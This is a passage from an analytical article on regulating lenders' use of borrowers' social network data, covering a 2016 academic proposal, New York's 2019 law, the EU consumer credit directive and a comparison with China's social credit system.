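| 50% | 13.2% | $79 |
| 90% | 16.4% | $111 |

The proposal protects people who ask from getting worse terms than the lender's usual criteria would give them, but it doesn't stop the lender from changing those criteria for everyone. To do that, the lender only has to look at its losses and adjust its standard rate.

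The promise that a request can't hurt may even add to the pressure. Risky borrowers also have nothing to lose by asking, so nearly everyone might ask. The standard rate would then go to people whose profiles look bad and people who value their privacy, and the lender couldn't tell them apart.

How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a person's "particular circumstances", which Packin and Lev-Aretz don't define. In one of the medical rule's examples, an applicant asks the lender to consider that a disability explains missed payments. People with clean records have no reason to make such a request, so it doesn't draw the safest borrowers out of the pool, as a request based on impressive friends would. If regulators accepted only requests that explained a problem in someone's record, few people would use the exception, and the standard rate would hardly change.

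Under the CFPB's medical rule, standard language in an application form doesn't count as a request, even if the applicant signs it. If the proposal copied this safeguard, lenders couldn't collect everyone's consent automatically, though they could still advertise the discount. PIRG's *Do better Facebook friends mean a better credit score?* raised a similar worry about laws that protect employees' passwords, that few applicants in a bad job market would refuse if employers could ask for the information with consent.

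Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz write in their conclusion that unraveling "is here to stay", which is hard to reconcile with their assurance that the exception would create no new baseline.

### What happens to the friends' data

The proposal only partly protects the applicant's contacts. The rule on derivative social information should stop a lender from building separate files on contacts and using them when those people apply for loans. Outside the special programs, the ban would also stop Lenddo's practice of lowering the scores of a defaulter's friends, because the tie to the defaulter is social information about each friend, and a friend is unlikely to ask a lender to use it.

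The proposal is less clear about what a lender may do when an applicant makes a request. The exception mentions only the applicant's own social information, but the rule against using contacts' data "independently" suggests that a lender may use it alongside the applicant's data. If so, the applicant's request also lets the lender use the contacts' data, and the proposal does not require anyone to ask the contacts or even tell them.

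The definition of derivative social information also omits friends' credit ratings, which the scheme in the patent that Facebook bought would have averaged. It covers only the contacts' own ties, their activities on platforms and their payments for premium services. The ban on using the applicant's list of friends would normally keep a lender from finding out whose ratings to average, but not once the applicant has asked the lender to use the list.

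Limiting the request exception to the applicant's own conduct would close both gaps. Based on De Cnudde and colleagues' evidence, it might reduce accuracy only slightly. Requiring every contact to consent would also protect the friends, but someone with 400 friends could hardly get consent from all of them.

### People without credit files

A complete ban would most hurt people who have no usable credit score. The special program exception is meant to spare them. Packin and Lev-Aretz list as possible beneficiaries groups that often lack a score, such as students and immigrants, along with the elderly and ethnic minorities. Under the exception, a lender that wanted to reach these groups could write a plan and continue to score them by their online contacts.

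The program exception keeps most of the benefit that lenders promised, but also much of the harm. Under the request exception, social information can help an applicant but never hurt them. The program exception has no such rule, so a student with no credit file could apply to a program and be turned down for having poor friends. People with ordinary credit scores would be free of such judgments, while people without scores would still have a reason to drop friends. Packin and Lev-Aretz complained that privacy was becoming something for the wealthy, and their own exception could have a similar effect.

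In the program's defense, many of these applicants would otherwise get no loan, so even a flawed score might improve their chances. The program could keep that advantage by using social information to approve people but not to reject them. Some would still fail to qualify, but only because the lender had too little other information about them. The lender would bear the losses from ignoring warnings in the social information, and might offer fewer loans.

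Under a 2026 change in federal law, for-profit lenders may no longer use traits such as race to decide who qualifies for a special credit program, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). A company therefore could not limit a program to ethnic minorities, one of the groups Packin and Lev-Aretz list. It could probably still offer one to anyone without a credit score, since having no score is not a protected trait.

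The need for the exception also depends on what other information lenders can use. If rent, phone and utility payments can produce a reliable score, a ban on social information harms people without credit files much less. In *The Presumption of Creditworthiness*, which a review in Jotwell discusses, Nakita Cuttino questions lenders' presumption that people without scores are bad risks. She would reverse it, which would help these people without lenders looking at their friends.

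### Other scholars' remedies

No legal scholar appears to have published a detailed reply to the terms of the right. Related work has mostly taken the approach that Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz rejected. Hurley and Adebayo's *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* also considers existing law inadequate, but it proposes a model law to make scoring systems accurate, transparent and unbiased. A later law journal note, *Current Regulatory Challenges in Consumer Credit Scoring Using Alternative Data-Driven Methodologies*, builds on that model law and would require lenders to disclose how they define creditworthiness.

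Disclosure of that kind is more modest than publishing a formula, and easier to understand. For example, a lender might define a creditworthy borrower as one who repays on time or as one who brings in the most profit, and applicants would have good reason to want to know which. A law that required only accuracy, openness and equal treatment would still let lenders judge people by their friends if the method met those requirements, but Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz would forbid the practice even then.

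## Laws, lending practice and the comparison with China since 2016

New York and the European Union have since restricted lenders' use of online contacts. New York's law covers little more than friends' credit records. The European directive goes much further, but many member states were late in writing it into national law.

### New York's ban on using friends' credit records

Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the New York law on November 25, 2019, and it took effect immediately. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law and the banking law* (2019), forbids credit bureaus to collect, evaluate, report or keep on file any of the following:

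- the creditworthiness of people in a consumer's social network, for the purpose of judging the consumer
- the average creditworthiness of those people
- any group score that is not the consumer's own

The same ban applies to licensed lenders. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 340*, a lender needs this license to charge more than the ordinary legal rate on loans of up to $25,000 to individuals or $50,000 to businesses. Banks generally lend under their own charters, so the law affects them mainly through the scores they buy from credit bureaus.

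The ban rules out averaging the credit ratings of an applicant's contacts, the method in the patent that Facebook bought. It would also rule out Lenddo's practice of refusing people whose friends had paid late.

A lender may still count an applicant's friends and note how often they interact, as LendUp did, and it may read the applicant's own posts. It may apparently also consider where the friends work or went to school, as long as it doesn't use those facts to estimate the friends' creditworthiness. That limit is hard to enforce, because a formula could favor applicants with friends from a certain college, on the grounds that such applicants tend to repay, without rating the friends. The law also defines a social network as people whom the consumer has authorized to be part of their "social media communications and network", which probably leaves out the contact list on a phone.

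Newsday traced the bill to the FICO chief executive's 2015 remark about the word "wasted", though the law doesn't stop a credit bureau from counting that word in an applicant's own profile. FICO's spokesman told Newsday that people had misunderstood the remark and that social data did not meet the company's scientific standards. But the governor's statement, which the radio station WLEA reprinted in *New State Law Forbids Consumer Reporting Agencies From Looking At People's Social* (2019), described FICO as moving to add social networks to its formula.

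Under the law, only licensed lenders must certify that their scoring formulas leave out a person's internet viewing history, but several accounts make it sound broader. Newsday reported in its opening line that online activity can't affect a credit score at all. The law firm Orrick, in *New York blocks use of social networks in credit decisions* (2019), reported that neither lenders nor credit bureaus may use a person's internet viewing history. A later bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *NY S00570*, would have barred both lenders and credit bureaus from using a person's internet use or viewing history. The credit bureau rules in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 380-J* still did not include that ban in August 2026.

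Assembly member Marcos Crespo introduced a nearly identical version of the law on January 29, 2016, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A9150A* (2016). Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's article had not yet appeared, and nothing suggests that the law came from it. The sponsors gave reasons similar to the article's, though. Cuomo called the practice an invasion of privacy that would penalize low-income New Yorkers, and state senator Brian Kavanagh compared it to redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighborhoods, often because of their residents' race.

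Unlike the 2016 proposal, the law names the state's financial regulator and its consumer protection division as enforcers. Both must use their hotlines to record complaints from people who believe that a group score cost them credit. An unnamed official told Newsday that the state had received no complaints that year about internet or social media use affecting credit scores. But rejected applicants can rarely tell whether their friends' records affected the decision, so the lack of complaints does not show that nobody used such data.

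The law has none of the proposal's five exceptions. An applicant can't ask a bureau or licensed lender to consider friends' good credit, so nobody comes under pressure to ask. It also doesn't exempt programs that serve people without scores. A lender could probably still check the credit of a friend who guarantees a loan, because it would be judging the guarantor rather than the borrower.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's recent argument against state laws on credit reporting may also threaten the rules for credit bureaus.

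### The European directive

Article 18(3) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to check creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. It must not include data that European privacy law treats as sensitive, such as data on health, religion and ethnic origin. The lender may get the information from internal or external sources, including the consumer, but "social networks shall not be considered as an external source".

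In the European Union, Article 19(5) forbids lenders and credit intermediaries to process social network data contained in a credit database. Otherwise, a lender might get around the restriction by buying the data from a database and naming the database as its source. Article 19(5) does not forbid the database to hold the data, whereas New York forbids credit bureaus even to collect friends' credit records.

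According to its preamble, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on credit agreements* (2023) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including loans under €200 and "buy now, pay later" offers. It excludes mortgages. It also excludes loans to businesses, so it would not cover a lender like Kabbage.

If a lender uses automated processing of personal data, applicants also have the right to ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. This right, which the 2016 proposal lacks, partly answers Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's complaint that a rejected applicant has nothing to challenge.

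### What if the applicant volunteers the data?

The directive doesn't directly settle whether a lender may use social media data that the applicant provides. If an applicant gives a lender their Facebook password, the lender takes the data from the network, so the ban should apply despite the applicant's permission. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the applicant downloads the data and sends the lender a file, because Article 18(3) lists the consumer as a permitted source.

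Even then, the lender may use only information that bears on the applicant's finances and is necessary for the loan. An employment history from LinkedIn might qualify, but a list of friends would be much less likely to, and it might also reveal the applicant's religion or ethnic origin. The preamble also leaves in force the EU's general privacy law, under which one person's consent does not count as consent from their friends.

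This limit on content could prevent much of the unraveling that the proposal's request exception allows. A lender that can't consider a list of friends has no reason to offer a discount for one. Lenders could still offer a discount for an employment history, but that would not encourage anyone to drop a friend.

The table compares which firms and loans the three sets of rules cover. Some entries are interpretations, because the texts do not address every case.

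| May a lender... | 2016 proposal | New York law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| average friends' credit ratings? | Only under an exception | No | No |
| count friends on a social network? | Only under an exception | Yes | No |
| search the applicant's profile for certain words? | Only under an exception | Yes | No |
| use a profile that the applicant sends in? | On a formal request, and only to the applicant's benefit | Yes, except for friends' credit records | Perhaps, if it concerns the applicant's finances |
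| score people without credit files by their contacts? | Yes, under a written program | Not by the contacts' credit records | No |
| use a phone company's call records? | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, because they say little directly about finances |

The directive is closer to what Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz wanted than New York's law is, and for people without credit files it is stricter than their proposal. Member states can't easily soften it, because the preamble bars them from keeping or adding national rules that differ from the parts the directive harmonizes.

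### How far member states have got

Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states had to pass the necessary laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*, lists the directive as in force since November 20, 2026.

Not every borrower in the EU can rely on the directive yet. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains. In a country that has not passed a law to implement the directive, a borrower generally can't invoke it against a private lender.

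In January 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 member states for missing the first deadline. On October 1 it sent a second warning to the 16 that had not reported full transposition, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. The Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico, in *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026), reported that the 16 countries had two months to respond before the Commission could take them to court and seek fines. The warning concerned full transposition, so some of them may have passed part of the necessary law.

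Spain had not passed its reform by the November 2026 date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). The trade association Handelsverband reported in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) that Austria put the directive into effect through a new consumer credit law.

### Lending practice and federal law

In the United States, the large scoring companies never started using data about borrowers' friends, which Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz had feared they would. FICO denied doing so in 2019, which is consistent with online lenders' retreat from the practice starting in 2016. Elsewhere, loan apps that copy the contact list from a borrower's phone have been a more persistent problem. Some apps use the list to assess the borrower, and some use it to harass friends and relatives when a payment is late.

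Phone platforms and financial regulators have tried to stop this by limiting the data that loan apps can collect. Since 2023, Google has barred personal loan apps in its Play store from accessing users' contacts and photos. The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 rules on digital lending require lenders to keep their apps from accessing contact lists and call logs.

The federal rule change of July 2026 weakened one of the main legal deterrents in the United States to scoring people by their friends. A bank that did so would now have much less reason to fear the disparate impact lawsuit that Rieke expected. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and disparate impact claims over housing are still possible, so the change matters most for products such as car loans and credit cards.

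Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz later turned to credit scores based on blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, in *Decentralized Credit Scoring: Black Box 3.0* (2024). These scores could bring back the problem of friends' data in another form, because a public ledger shows which accounts have paid each other. A lender that examines one borrower's history therefore also sees the people the borrower deals with. New York's definition of a social network would probably not cover these ledgers, and they are not social networks in the ordinary sense of the European directive either.

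### China's social credit system

The 2016 article's footnote on China, number 87, cites Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, and calls the Chinese system "more extreme". Whether that is right depends on which Chinese program is meant.

China's social credit system began to take its present form with a State Council plan for 2014 to 2020, which aimed to make officials, companies, courts and the public more trustworthy. In practice, government bodies record whether people and firms obey particular rules, and put serious offenders on blacklists. Agencies share some of these lists, so an offense in one area can bring penalties in another.

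The best-known blacklist, kept by the Supreme People's Court, names people who are able to obey a court judgment, often an order to repay a debt, but fail to do so. People on the list can lose the right to buy plane tickets and many high-speed rail tickets, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Paying the debt normally gets a person off the list.

Some cities have tried points systems as well. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained more for good deeds such as volunteering, and lost some for violations such as traffic offenses. China has no national score for each citizen, but these local experiments helped create the impression that it does.

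The central government has also tried to limit local excesses. In December 2020, the State Council's General Office told agencies that blacklists and penalties needed a basis in law or central policy. In March 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures that continued this approach. The measures called for more consistent records and easier ways for people and firms to repair them, and did not introduce a score for every citizen.

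Sesame Credit is a commercial product that Ant Financial, an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, launched in January 2015. It gave users of the payment app Alipay a score from 350 to 950 based on their credit history, ability to pay, personal details, behavior and social relationships. Users with high scores could book a hotel room or rent a bicycle without a deposit.

The government's program and Sesame Credit overlapped, since Sesame Credit took data from the court's blacklist and lowered the scores of people on it. But the central bank gave no personal credit reporting license to Ant or the seven other firms it had let prepare for one. In 2018 it instead licensed Baihang Credit, a joint venture in which all eight firms held shares. Sesame Credit continued mainly as a loyalty and deposit program.

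### Where the comparison holds

Some Western writers see a parallel in the United States. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that American finance and internet companies already rate people by secret methods, with serious effects on their credit and work. On this view, scoring can become pervasive without a government plan.

China specialists object that the Chinese half of the comparison is often wrong. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, complained in *China through a glass, darkly* (2017) that foreign reports had confused separate programs. Creemers's later paper, *China's Social Credit System: An Evolving Practice of Control* (2018), described fairly crude lists and penalties rather than a sophisticated scoring system. Vincent Brussee's *China's Social Credit System Is Actually Quite Boring* (2021) stressed that much of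 the system concerns whether businesses follow regulations.

These two positions are compatible. Pasquale's criticism of American firms doesn't depend on how the Chinese government treats its citizens. The specialists don't deny that blacklists can be harsh, but their work undermines the common, simplified description of Lenddo or Facebook as a step toward a Chinese national score.

Sesame Credit is the closest match for Lenddo, since both were private scores that took social relationships into account. Lenddo went further in at least one respect by openly lowering the scores of a defaulter's friends. The court's blacklist also affects people other than the debtor, as when a debtor's child can't attend a private school. Rongcheng's points gave residents a reason to behave as the authorities wished, much as a score based on friends gives borrowers a reason to choose their friends with a lender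 in mind.

The comparison is weaker on who does the scoring and why. Lenders want to predict whether they will be repaid, and an applicant rejected by one can try another that uses a different formula. Chinese courts and agencies want to enforce judgments and regulations, and people can't choose another court if they dislike the result. The footnote's "more extreme" is fair as a description of the sanctions, because the court's list can restrict how someone travels, while social credit scoring can lead a lender to refuse a loan or charge more for it.

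Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some social scoring by both governments and companies. The ban includes scores based on social behavior that lead to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, so a lender that used an AI system to judge applicants by their friendships might break it.

In another respect, the lenders' method is harder to defend than the court's. The court lists people for their own failure to obey a judgment, and they can usually get off the list by complying. An applicant marked down for having friends with bad credit may have paid every bill on time, and can't fix the problem by settling a debt.
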